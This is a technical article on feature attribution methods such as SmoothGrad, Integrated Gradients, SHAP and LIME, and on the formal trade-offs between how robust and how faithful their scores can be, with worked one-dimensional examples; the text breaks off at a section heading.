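# Formal limits on attribution methods that are both robust and faithful to the model

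## Attribution methods and the meanings of robustness and fidelity

A feature attribution method explains one prediction of a machine learning model by giving each input feature a score for its part in that prediction. Suppose a bank's model estimates how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. For one applicant, the method might return a high positive score for income, a negative score for existing debt and a score near zero for age. Doctors can use such scores to decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis, rejected applicants can use them to look for something they could change, and engineers can use them to catch a model that relies on a watermark in an X-ray.

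Users generally want attribution scores to be robust, meaning that similar cases get similar scores, and faithful, meaning that the scores accurately reflect what the model does. Several theorems limit how far one method can be both. Each theorem depends on exact definitions of the two words, and these definitions vary a good deal. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the mathematical definitions in use, points out that one paper may call a property robustness while another calls it stability, or even fidelity.

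A model $f$ takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ of $d$ features and returns one number, such as a probability. An attribution method takes $f$ and $x$ and returns a vector $\phi(x) = (\phi_1(x), \dots, \phi_d(x))$, with one score per feature. Some methods also require a baseline, which is a reference input $x'$ or a distribution of inputs to compare $x$ with. For image models, the baseline is often an all-black picture.

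### Five methods

The simplest method is the gradient,

$$\phi(x) = \nabla f(x),$$

whose scores are the rates at which the output changes as each feature moves slightly and the others stay put. For deep networks these rates can be erratic. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved an image by so little that a person could not see the difference, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. The partial derivatives for a single pixel still changed significantly. Their remedy was to average the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

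$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

With many samples, SmoothGrad computes the gradient of a blurred model whose output at $x$ is the average of $f$ over noisy copies of $x$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, derive this identity and note that it fails for the common variant that averages absolute values.

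Integrated Gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, uses a baseline:

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients averages each partial derivative of the model's output along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the feature's input value minus its baseline value.

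SHAP comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides the winnings of a team among its players. Let $v(S)$ be the expected output of the model when only the features in a set $S$ are known, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define

$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

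which is the average change in the expected output when feature $i$ becomes known, taken over all the orders in which the features could become known. Many implementations fill in the unknown features without regard to the known ones. That "interventional" version agrees with the formula above when the features are independent, and in general not otherwise.

LIME fits a small linear model. It switches parts of the input off at random (words in a text, patches in an image), records in a vector $z'$ of ones and zeros which parts remain, runs the model on each altered input $z$, and chooses the weights that solve

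$$\phi(x) = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2.$$

The factor $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ gives altered inputs close to $x$ more influence on the fit. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) also caps the number of non-zero weights so that a person can read the result.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that these five methods all fit a linear function to $f$ and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and the error they minimise. Adding Gaussian noise and matching gradients gives SmoothGrad, and shrinking the noise to zero gives the plain gradient. Scaling the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1 gives IG with a zero baseline (as slopes, before the multiplication by the input). Switching features off and matching outputs gives LIME or SHAP, depending on the weights.

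### One function, two answers

Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-feature example that is worth working through. Let

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t).$$

The function is $f(x) = x$ for $x$ below 1 and $f(x) = 1$ from 1 upward. At the input $x = 2$, the gradient is 0. With the baseline $x' = 0$, IG follows the path $2\alpha$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 while $\alpha < 1/2$ and 0 afterwards, so the integral is $1/2$ and the IG score is $2 \times 1/2 = 1$.

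Sundararajan and colleagues count the gradient's zero as a defect, since the output rose from 0 to 1 and only $x$ could have caused the rise. But zero is the right answer for someone who wants to know whether moving $x$ from 2 to 2.1 would change the output. Both numbers are correct answers to different questions, and most of the confusion about the word "faithful" comes from using it for both.

### Kinds of robustness

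Input robustness concerns small changes to $x$ while the model stays fixed. Its weakest form is continuity: as one input approaches another, so do their scores. A stronger form limits the speed of change. A method is $L$-Lipschitz if

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\| \le L\,\|x - y\| \quad \text{for all } x, y,$$

so the scores move at most $L$ times as far as the input does, and the smallest such $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. In the example above the gradient jumps from 1 to 0 at $x = 1$, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The IG score with baseline 0 is $\min(x, 1)$, which has Lipschitz constant 1. SmoothGrad returns the share of noise draws that land to the left of 1, and with $\sigma = 0.5$ that share falls smoothly from one half at $x = 1$ to about 2 percent at $x = 2$. Its Lipschitz constant is about 0.8, and halving the noise doubles it.

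Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, prefer a measure that they can estimate by sampling. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the scores within a radius $r$ of the input:

$$\max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\phi(y) - \phi(x)\|.$$

An $L$-Lipschitz method has max-sensitivity of at most $Lr$. The converse fails because a method can jump inside the radius and still have a modest max-sensitivity if the jump is small. Both measures depend on the worst point in the region, so a method that is stable except at a few isolated inputs scores much better when sensitivity is averaged over the region.

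All of these measures depend on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by 1,000 divides the Lipschitz constant $L$ by 1,000 without changing any ranking of the features, so a bound on $L$ means little until something else fixes the scale. A low constant is also not always desirable, because if the model changes quickly around $x$, accurate scores may have to change quickly too.

Retraining stability is a separate property, which concerns how much the scores at a fixed $x$ change when the model is trained again with another random seed or on similar data. Gradients and IG depend only on the function that the network computes, so two networks with different weights and identical outputs get identical scores. Retraining, however, usually produces a somewhat different function, and a method that is smooth in $x$ can still give the retrained model very different scores. This stability is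 only desirable between models that do similar things. When researchers replace a network's weights with random ones, the scores should change, and Subhash and colleagues treat it as a fault if they don't.

A third concern is that an attribution score at $x$ can change when the model changes only far from $x$. Compare the example $f$ with $h(x) = 1 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which falls from 3 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. The two models are identical above $x = 1$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0 for both, but the IG score is 1 for $f$ and $1 - 3 = -2$ for $h$. This difference is unavoidable if the score is meant as a comparison with the baseline, but it is a serious problem if the score is read as a description of the model around $x = 2$. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, identify this dependence on distant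 behaviour as one of two sources of the failures they prove.

### Kinds of fidelity

Researchers claim fidelity far more often than they define it. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By that count, 56 percent claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11 percent contained any formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. (The authors checked 25 of the classifications by hand and agreed with 88 percent of them.)

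The theorems use "fidelity" in at least four senses. The strictest is closeness to the gradient, measured by the gradient-matching error $\|\phi(x) - \nabla f(x)\|$. The gradient method has zero error by construction.

Another sense concerns prediction. If the scores are slopes, then multiplying them by a change in the input should predict the change in the output, and infidelity is the mean squared error of such predictions over a chosen set of perturbations. Everything turns on that choice. In the running example at $x = 2$, the gradient predicts that a small step to 1.9 changes nothing, which is right, and that a step all the way to 0 changes nothing, which is wrong by 1. IG's score of 1, spread over the 2 units between baseline and input, is a slope of $1/2$. That slope predicts the step to 0 exactly and gets the step to 1.9 wrong by 0.05. (The division matters. A gradient is an effect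 per unit of change and an IG score is a total effect, and Yeh and colleagues advise against comparing the two kinds directly.)

Bilodeau and colleagues define fidelity by what a reader could infer from a feature's score. Given two candidate descriptions of how the model depends on that feature within a radius $\delta$ of $x$, such as "rising" and "falling", the score is informative if a person who sees only the score can tell which description holds. The test is strict in that the person must succeed for every model in the class, but it allows the scores to take any values. A method that returned 17 for every rising model and −4 for every falling one would pass, despite a large gradient-matching error.

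The last sense, recourse sensitivity, is practical: a rejected applicant wants to know what to change. A method is recourse sensitive if its scores point in the direction of an allowed change that gets the desired result, wherever such a change exists. Only the direction of the scores matters. Matching the gradient perfectly does not guarantee recourse sensitivity. In the running example, someone at $x = 2$ who wants the output below $1/2$ must lower $x$ by more than 1.5, but the gradient there is zero and gives no direction.

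### Completeness and linearity

Two further properties appear in many of the proofs. An attribution method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output at $x$ and the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)],$$

where $\mu$ is the baseline distribution. With a single baseline point the last term is just $f(x')$. IG is complete by the fundamental theorem of calculus. SHAP is complete because, in any order of revealing the features, the successive changes in expected output add up to the total change. The gradient and SmoothGrad are not complete in general, and Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual weights do not reproduce the Shapley values, with the result that LIME can break completeness.

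Bilodeau and colleagues call an attribution method linear if, for any additive model $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, feature $j$'s score depends only on $f_j$, $x_j$ and the baseline for that feature. Many papers instead use linearity to mean that the scores for a weighted sum of two models equal the weighted sum of their scores. The second property implies the first if the method also gives zero to every feature that the model ignores.

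IG and the interventional version of SHAP are linear in the additive sense, but the version of SHAP that uses conditional expectations is not. For example, if $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and the two features are always equal in the data, knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. This version therefore gives each feature half of the total, although the model never uses $x_2$.

Completeness requires the attributions to sum to $f(x) - f(x')$ but doesn't determine how that total is divided among the features, so it doesn't guarantee fidelity. A method that gave every feature an equal share would be complete but useless for telling features apart. IG and the Shapley value are both complete, yet they can also disagree. For $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, IG returns $(1, 0)$ and the Shapley value returns $(1/2, 1/2)$. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one over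 the other "somewhat subjective". Further axioms can narrow the choice. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that IG is unique, and give four sets of axioms that do single it out within a class of methods. Even then, a method's uniqueness under a set of axioms doesn't show that its scores describe the model near $x$.

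The gap remains even with one feature, when there is no credit to divide among features. Let $g$ rise from 0 at $x = 0$ to 2 at $x = 1$ and then fall with slope −1, so that $g(2) = 1$. Every complete method with baseline 0 gives $g$ a score of 1 at $x = 2$, the same score it gives the flat-topped $f$. A reader who takes a positive score to mean that raising $x$ raises the output is wrong about both models. In Yeh and colleagues' terms, completeness means zero infidelity for a single perturbation, the step from $x$ to the baseline, and does not constrain infidelity for any shorter step.

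### The constant explanation

Robustness alone is trivial to achieve. Let $\phi(x) = c$ for every input and every model, where $c$ is a fixed vector. The Lipschitz constant is 0, the max-sensitivity is 0 at every radius, and the attribution doesn't change when the model is retrained or altered far from $x$. None of these quantities can be negative, so no method can be more robust by these measures. Yeh and colleagues call the explanation with the least sensitivity "a vacuous constant explanation".

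Any theorem about the limits of robust attribution must therefore include a fidelity condition that the constant explanation fails. Fidelity alone can be just as easy to achieve, since the gradient has zero gradient-matching error wherever it exists. The theorems that set robustness against fidelity concern achieving both at once.

For some models, robustness and fidelity do not conflict. If $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the gradient is $w$ everywhere, so the scores $\phi(x) = w$ are constant and exactly right. An impossibility theorem must therefore assume that the class of models includes a nonlinear function.

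### Reading an impossibility theorem

"No method can be both robust and faithful" can mean several claims of very different strength. The weakest is that every method fails on some model, perhaps a different one for each method. A stronger claim is that there is a single model on which every method fails. The strongest is that every method fails on every model, and linear models are usually an immediate counterexample to it.

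The running example $f$ shows how a single model can establish a limit on a whole class of attribution methods. Its slope is 1 just below $x = 1$ and 0 just above. Any continuous score, whatever its formula, has nearly the same value on both sides, so it must be off by close to $1/2$ or more on at least one of them. This argument applies only to inputs near the kink. At $x = 2$, a continuous score can match the slope perfectly.

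At $x = 2$, every complete method with baseline 0 gives the same score to the models $f$ and $g$ from the discussion of completeness. Any rule for interpreting that score must therefore give the same conclusion for both models, although one is flat at that point and the other is decreasing. This argument covers a smaller class of methods than the previous one. It does not apply to the gradient, which is not complete and differs between the two models.

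Some limits concern fidelity across different neighbourhoods of an input. Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem: if an explanation fits the model well in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least the distance between the model and the class of simple functions used to explain it. This does not affect a user who needs the explanation to fit only one neighbourhood. When a linear function is used to explain a linear model, that distance is zero, so the theorem imposes no limit.

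Most of these are worst-case results. They prove that the class contains a bad model but leave open whether training on real data tends to produce it. An average-case result needs a probability distribution over models and can depend heavily on the details. Bilodeau and colleagues take the models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and compare the sign of a complete score at $x = 1$ with the sign of the slope there. For $n = 2$ and a baseline spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, the score is $a/4 - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. The signs differ when $a$ is between $1/2$ and 4, which happens about 31 percent of the time.

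By their proposition, the score has the wrong sign between 25 and 50 percent of the time for any baseline under which $X^n$ averages between $1/2$ and 1. As printed, that condition is too weak. For $n = 2$, a baseline fixed at 0.9 satisfies it, but the score is then $0.19a - 0.1$, which has the wrong sign less than 1 percent of the time. Requiring the baseline to have mean zero restores the bound.

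## Matching the gradient with scores that change slowly

In this section, fidelity means a small gradient-matching error, $e(x) = \|\phi(x) - \nabla f(x)\|$, and robustness means a small Lipschitz constant in $x$ for a fixed model, except where a source uses another measure. The gradient jumps at a kink, so a continuous score must differ from it on at least one side. If the score is also $L$-Lipschitz, there are lower bounds on how large the error gets and how far from the kink it extends.

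### The two-point bound

Take two inputs $x$ and $y$ at distance $r$, and let $G = \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(y)\|$ be the distance between the gradients there. One route from $\nabla f(x)$ to $\nabla f(y)$ goes by way of the scores, through $\phi(x)$ and then $\phi(y)$. By the triangle inequality this detour is at least as long as the direct route:

$$G \;\le\; e(x) + \|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\| + e(y) \;\le\; e(x) + Lr + e(y).$$

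The two errors therefore add up to at least $G - Lr$, and the larger one is at least half of that:

$$\max\{e(x), e(y)\} \;\ge\; \frac{G - Lr}{2}.$$

The bound is nontrivial only when $G > Lr$, that is, when the gradient changes more between the two inputs than the scores can.

For models with one feature, no better general bound exists. Let $e$ be the smallest non-negative number that is at least $(|f'(x) - f'(y)| - L|x-y|)/2$ for every pair of inputs, and define

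$$\phi(x) = \inf_y \big[f'(y) + e + L|x - y|\big].$$

This $\phi$ is $L$-Lipschitz, because it is the lower envelope of functions that are. Setting $y = x$ shows that $\phi(x)$ is at most $f'(x) + e$, and the choice of $e$ keeps every term in the bracket at or above $f'(x) - e$. So the score stays within $e$ of the slope everywhere, and the worst pair of inputs fixes exactly how well an $L$-Lipschitz score can do. (Computing this $\phi$ would require the slope at every input, so it is a device for the proof and not a practical method.)

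### The absolute value function

Let $f(x) = |x|$, whose slope is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. Between −0.05 and 0.05, the gradient changes by $G = 2$ over a distance of $r = 0.1$. A score with $L = 4$ can change by at most 0.4 over that distance, so its error at one of the two inputs is at least $(2 - 0.4)/2 = 0.8$. The larger of the two errors is smallest when the score is −0.2 at the left input and 0.2 at the right, where the true slopes are −1 and 1.

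SmoothGrad comes very close to this. For $|x|$, its average slope over noisy copies of the input is the probability of landing to the right of zero minus the probability of landing to the left:

$$\phi_\sigma(x) = 2\,\Phi(x/\sigma) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is $2/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about $0.80/\sigma$. That slope is its Lipschitz constant.

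| Noise σ | Lipschitz constant L | Score at 0.05 | Error | Least possible error for that L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.99 | 0.197 | 0.803 | 0.801 |
| 0.1 | 7.98 | 0.383 | 0.617 | 0.601 |
| 0.05 | 15.96 | 0.683 | 0.317 | 0.202 |
| 0.02 | 39.89 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0 |

With $\sigma = 0.2$, the two inputs are a quarter of a standard deviation from zero, where the curve is still almost straight, and SmoothGrad nearly meets the bound. With $\sigma = 0.05$, they are a full standard deviation from zero, where the curve has started to flatten. SmoothGrad then falls short of the bound because its slope is $L$ only at zero. The score $\max(-1, \min(1, Lx))$ keeps the full slope $L$ until it reaches 1 and then stays constant. It gives 0.798 at $x = 0.05$, which meets the bound exactly.

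SmoothGrad would return that clipped line if its noise were uniform over an interval instead of Gaussian. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, tested uniform noise on image networks under the name Uniform Gradient. They found that scores resisted deliberate attacks better with Gaussian noise on the datasets with small images, and with uniform noise on the one with large images. So the ranking of the two in this one-dimensional example does not carry over directly to practice.

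A larger $L$ does not reduce the worst error, because as the two inputs approach zero, $Lr$ vanishes and the bound tends to 1 for every finite $L$. It does narrow the zone of error. For the pair $-t$ and $t$, the bound is $1 - Lt$, which reaches zero at $t = 1/L$, so the zone extends 0.25 to each side of the kink when $L = 4$ and about 0.06 when $L = 16$. The total squared error over the whole line also shrinks as $L$ grows. The smallest total that an $L$-Lipschitz score can achieve for $|x|$ is $2/(3L)$, and the clipped line achieves it. A larger $L$ can therefore improve average fidelity over many inputs, but it cannot guarantee fidelity at every input.

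These constants apply to the exact average, but software estimates that average from a finite number $n$ of noise draws. If it reuses the same draws at every input, the estimated score for $|x|$ is a step function with jumps of height $2/n$, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. If it uses new draws each time, two runs at the same input give slightly different scores.

If no slope of the model exceeds $B$ in size, the Lipschitz constant of exact SmoothGrad is at most about $0.80B/\sigma$, and $|x|$ reaches this bound with $B = 1$. Wang and colleagues prove that if the outputs lie between $-F$ and $F$, the constant is at most $2F/\sigma^2$, however steep the slopes are. This second bound can be loose. For outputs between −1 and 1 and $\sigma = 0.2$, it gives 50, while the first bound gives about 4 if the slopes are at most 1 in size.

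### What the bound assumes

The derivation assumes nothing about how $\phi$ computes its scores. It doesn't require a baseline, completeness or a particular kind of network, and it also applies to methods that nobody has invented yet. It does require that the gradient exist at both inputs and that the error and the change in the scores be measured in the same norm.

The main assumption is that scores should match the gradient in size as well as direction. At $x = 0.05$, SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.2$ understates the slope of $|x|$ by 80 percent, but its sign is correct at every input except zero. That is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether raising $x$ raises the output. The correct sign depends on the symmetry of the example, however. If the slope is −1 to the left of zero and 3 to the right, SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.2$ returns a positive score for every input between about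 −0.13 and 0, where the function is falling.

A user who cares about steps larger than the distance to the kink may find a blend of the slopes on both sides more useful than the exact slope at a point. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing lowered both infidelity and sensitivity on images of handwritten digits.

The choice of norm also matters for robustness. Two score vectors can be close in Euclidean distance and still rank the features differently. For example, $(0.50, 0.49)$ and $(0.49, 0.50)$ are only 0.014 apart but rank different features first. Chen, Guo and colleagues raise this objection to norm-based measures of stability in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*. A small $L$ protects the ranking only where the gaps between scores are large compared with $Lr$.

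### Smoothing any model

The example does not show whether smoothing makes explanations less faithful in general or only around a well-chosen kink. In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model yields robust explanations. They also prove that if a model is not robust, composing it with a kernel, which averages it locally, gives strictly more robust explanations. These explanations may become less faithful as they become more robust, and Tan and Tian prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad. They report experiments on six explanation methods and four model backbones that agree with the theory.

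Their measure of faithfulness compares explanations with the model's behaviour under random perturbations. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* that this measure reduces to gradient matching when the perturbations are Gaussian and the comparison uses Euclidean distance. In that case, the trade-off for SmoothGrad follows from a short argument.

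Increasing $\sigma$ never makes SmoothGrad less robust, because it cannot raise the Lipschitz constant. SmoothGrad with a large $\sigma$ is the same as SmoothGrad with a smaller $\sigma$ averaged over random shifts of the input, and averaging shifted copies of an $L$-Lipschitz function gives another $L$-Lipschitz function.

For fidelity, split the gradient into waves, as Fourier analysis allows. Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies a wave of frequency $\omega$ by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$. It removes the fraction $1 - e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$ of every wave, and that fraction grows with $\sigma$. The squared gradient-matching error, added up over all inputs, therefore grows with $\sigma$ for every model whose gradient is not constant, provided that the total is finite. (At a single input the error can go down again as $\sigma$ grows, because the average may drift away from the true gradient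 and come back.)

Smoothing removes more of the model's gradient when the gradient oscillates faster. With $\sigma = 0.2$, it keeps 98 percent of a wave of frequency 1, 61 percent of a wave of frequency 5 and 14 percent of a wave of frequency 10.

Tan and Tian say that their argument holds for any model, which would not be true without the word "may" in their claim. For a linear model, every average of gradients equals the gradient, so smoothing changes neither robustness nor faithfulness. In line with their claim, *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) finds that stronger Gaussian smoothing reduces fidelity to the plain gradient and improves stability under retraining.

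### Frequencies in image explanations

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, built a way of measuring the trade-off on this wave picture. They observe that many explanation methods compute the gradient of some smoother surrogate $\tilde f$ in place of the model $f$. Their "explanation gap" is the squared gradient-matching error between the two, added up over inputs:

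$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde f) = \int \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x)\|^2\, dx \;\propto\; \int \omega^2\, |\hat f(\omega) - \hat{\tilde f}(\omega)|^2\, d\omega.$$

The hats denote Fourier transforms. The plain gradient has no surrogate, so it has no gap. The factor $\omega^2$ appears because taking a gradient multiplies each wave by its frequency, so the gap puts most weight on the fast waves that smoothing removes. This multiplication also makes raw gradients look noisy, because it amplifies the fast components of the model. Noise averaging damps them again.

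Nobody can compute the Fourier transform of a large network directly, so Mehrpanah and colleagues measure the expected frequency of the map of scores over an image, which is high when scores change rapidly from one pixel to the next. They use the change in expected frequency between the plain gradient and another method as a proxy for the explanation gap. A theorem connects the frequency of the gradient map to that of the network. For data such as images, where neighbouring features resemble each other, sharp changes in the model's output as pixel values vary go together with rapid changes in the gradient across the image. The proof approximates networks by kernel methods, and they advise caution where that approximation is known to be misleading.

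Variation between pixels is a different property from robustness to input changes. A map that is smooth across pixels can still change abruptly when the input changes, and a grainy one may barely change. The results therefore bear on the two-point bound through the gradient-matching error, and only indirectly through the Lipschitz constant.

The experiments compare ordinary ReLU networks with networks that use a rounded version of the ReLU, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta t})$. The curve is very round when $\beta$ is small and approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. The table gives expected frequencies (times 10,000) on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, with the change from the plain gradient in brackets. GradCAM builds a coarse map from an inner layer of the network.

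| Method | ReLU network | Rounded network, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 (0) | 0.202 (0) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.196 (0.005) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 (0.007) | 0.205 (0.003) |
| GradCAM | 0.293 (0.097) | 0.177 (0.025) |

On the ReLU network, SmoothGrad and GradCAM produce smoother maps but leave a large gap. The plain gradient of the rounded network is smoother than either of them and has no gap. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the severity of the trade-off depends on the model as well as the attribution method.

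A serious weakness of the proxy is that the spectrum is unaffected by shifts and rotations, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage. A map moved twenty pixels to the left can score a gap of zero while highlighting the wrong part of the picture. Similarly, the small figure for integrated gradients shows only that its maps vary about as rapidly as gradient maps, not that the scores agree. A large change in expected frequency is good evidence that a method has departed from the gradient, but a small change is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

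The results vary with architecture. On a pretrained vision transformer, the gap for SmoothGrad was 0.001, against 0.017 on a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. When the team trained two transformers from scratch, the one with ReLU units had a slightly lower expected frequency (0.239) than the one with smoother units (0.248), the reverse of what the theory predicts. They suggest that transformers may not fit the kernel their analysis assumes. Among convolutional networks, depth made little difference to the fast components, while batch normalisation, a common rescaling step inside networks, made them much stronger.

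### Choosing the balance directly

SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.05$ had an error of 0.32 where another score with the same Lipschitz constant had 0.20. Turning up the noise moves a user along some path between fidelity and robustness, but not necessarily along the best one. Tadesse and colleagues make this complaint about existing methods in general, and replace the noise setting with an explicit objective. For a set of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ the part that concerns fidelity and robustness is

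$$\sum_n \|\phi(x_n) - \nabla f(x_n)\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{n, m} S_{nm}\, \|\phi(x_n) - \phi(x_m)\|^2,$$

where $S_{nm}$ is large for similar inputs and $\lambda$ sets the price of a difference between their scores. Their method minimises this sum, if desired with further terms for the smoothness of scores across features and for the number of features that receive a score.

The $|x|$ example has an exact solution. With the two inputs −0.05 and 0.05 and $S_{12} = S_{21} = 1$, call the scores $a$ and $b$. The objective is

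$$(a+1)^2 + (b-1)^2 + 2\lambda(a-b)^2,$$

and its minimum is at $b = -a = 1/(1 + 4\lambda)$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ returns the gradient. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives scores of −0.2 and 0.2, an error of 0.8 and a rate of change of 4 between the inputs, which is the very point that the two-point bound allows for $L = 4$. A weight of about 0.063 gives the best possible scores for $L = 16$. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, both scores go to zero and the method becomes the constant explanation.

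Every choice of $\lambda$ meets the bound exactly when there are only two inputs. The match is less exact with more inputs because the robustness term is an average over pairs, so one abrupt jump among thousands of pairs adds little to it. Minimising the average therefore does not guarantee any particular $L$. Tadesse and colleagues also define a version that penalises the largest difference instead, for when the user can list all the inputs in advance.

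The problem is harder when requests arrive one at a time. The best score at one input depends on the scores at its neighbours, which depend on their own neighbours, so the method has to determine the scores for the whole input space together. Tadesse and colleagues show that the averaged objective is equivalent to Gaussian process regression, a standard statistical technique for fitting smooth functions to noisy data. It treats the gradients at sampled inputs as noisy readings of a hidden, slowly varying explanation and computes the most probable explanation given those readings.

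They remark that faithfulness, robustness, smoothness across features and low complexity are all attainable together only if the model has a constant gradient. For faithfulness and robustness alone, a constant gradient is both necessary and sufficient, as long as the similarity weights link all the inputs. The sum above can be zero only if the scores equal the gradients and linked inputs have equal scores, which makes every gradient the same. When the other two properties are also required, a constant gradient is still necessary but no longer sufficient. A linear model with weights 1 and 5 has perfectly faithful and robust scores, but they differ across features and neither is zero.

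The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the purpose. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which people did better with faithful explanations when auditing a model for compliance, and with robust ones when reasoning about what the model would do in a new case.

### Changing the model instead

All the methods so far take the model as given. The bound also suggests another way out, which is to reduce $G$. For a model with continuous second derivatives, the Hessian is the matrix of those derivatives, and its largest eigenvalue in absolute value is the curvature in the most curved direction. If this curvature is at most $H$ everywhere between $x$ and $y$, then

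$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(y)\| \le H\,\|x - y\|,$$

and so $G \le Hr$. The two-point bound becomes at most $(H - L)r/2$, which is zero or less once $L \ge H$. The plain gradient itself is then $H$-Lipschitz and has no gradient-matching error. Low curvature also makes the gradient a better predictor: by Taylor's theorem, the linear prediction for a step of length $s$ is off by at most $Hs^2/2$. Subhash and colleagues accordingly describe training for smoother gradients as a way to improve faithfulness and sensitivity together.

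Limiting a model's slope does not ensure that its gradient changes slowly. Wang and colleagues state in their first theorem that if a model is $L$-Lipschitz near an input, its gradient has a Lipschitz constant there of at most order $L$. The function $|x|$ is a counterexample, because its slope never exceeds 1 in size but its gradient jumps by 2 at zero. A slope limit of $B$ does ensure that no two gradients differ by more than $2B$, which caps max-sensitivity but permits jumps.

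Methods that compare outputs instead of slopes can be robust without any limit on the model's curvature. Suppose a feature's score is the drop in output when a fixed baseline value replaces that feature. If the model is $B$-Lipschitz, each of the two outputs changes by at most $B\|x-y\|$ between inputs $x$ and $y$, so the score is $2B$-Lipschitz. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* derives upper bounds for a broad class of such methods and shows that better Lipschitz regularity in the model makes their scores more robust. However, this robustness does not guarantee that the scores match the gradient. For $|x|$ with baseline 0, the score is $|x|$ itself, which is positive on both sides of zero, while the gradient changes sign there.

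Rescaling the model's output also lowers $G$, but this helps no more than rescaling the scores. The model $0.1|x|$ has $G = 0.2$ across zero, and a score with $L = 4$ can match its gradient perfectly at −0.05 and 0.05. But relative to the model's slopes, that score changes as fast as a score with $L = 40$ does for $|x|$. A real improvement requires a model with less curvature relative to its slope.

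#### The error moves into the model

Smoothing only the explanation can leave an error that smoothing the model as well would remove. For $|x|$, SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.2$ returns the exact gradient of a blurred function that differs from $|x|$ by at most 0.16. As an explanation of $|x|$, this gradient is off by 0.80 at $x = 0.05$. If an engineer deploys the blurred function as the model, the same scores have no error.

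The engineer has changed the model. If $|x|$ was the correct relation between input and outcome, a less curved model must get some outcomes wrong. Let $g$ be any model with curvature of at most $H$. We may take $g$ to be symmetric around zero, since averaging it with its mirror image cannot increase its largest error. Then its slope at zero is 0, and between 0 and $1/H$ it rises by at most $1/(2H)$, while $|x|$ rises by $1/H$. The errors at these two points therefore differ by at least $1/(2H)$, so at least one of them must be $1/(4H)$ or more in size, a minimum that a rounded corner achieves.

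For $H = 4$ the minimum output error is 0.0625, and accepting it removes a slope error of 0.8 from the explanation. The scores now describe the new model correctly, but by the same two-point bound as before, that model's slopes differ from those of $|x|$ by at least 0.8 at −0.05 or 0.05. The new model therefore misdescribes the world near zero if the sharp change was real, like a legal threshold, but not if it was an accident of training. An auditor who has to explain a model already in use cannot replace it with a smoother one.

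#### Penalising curvature in training

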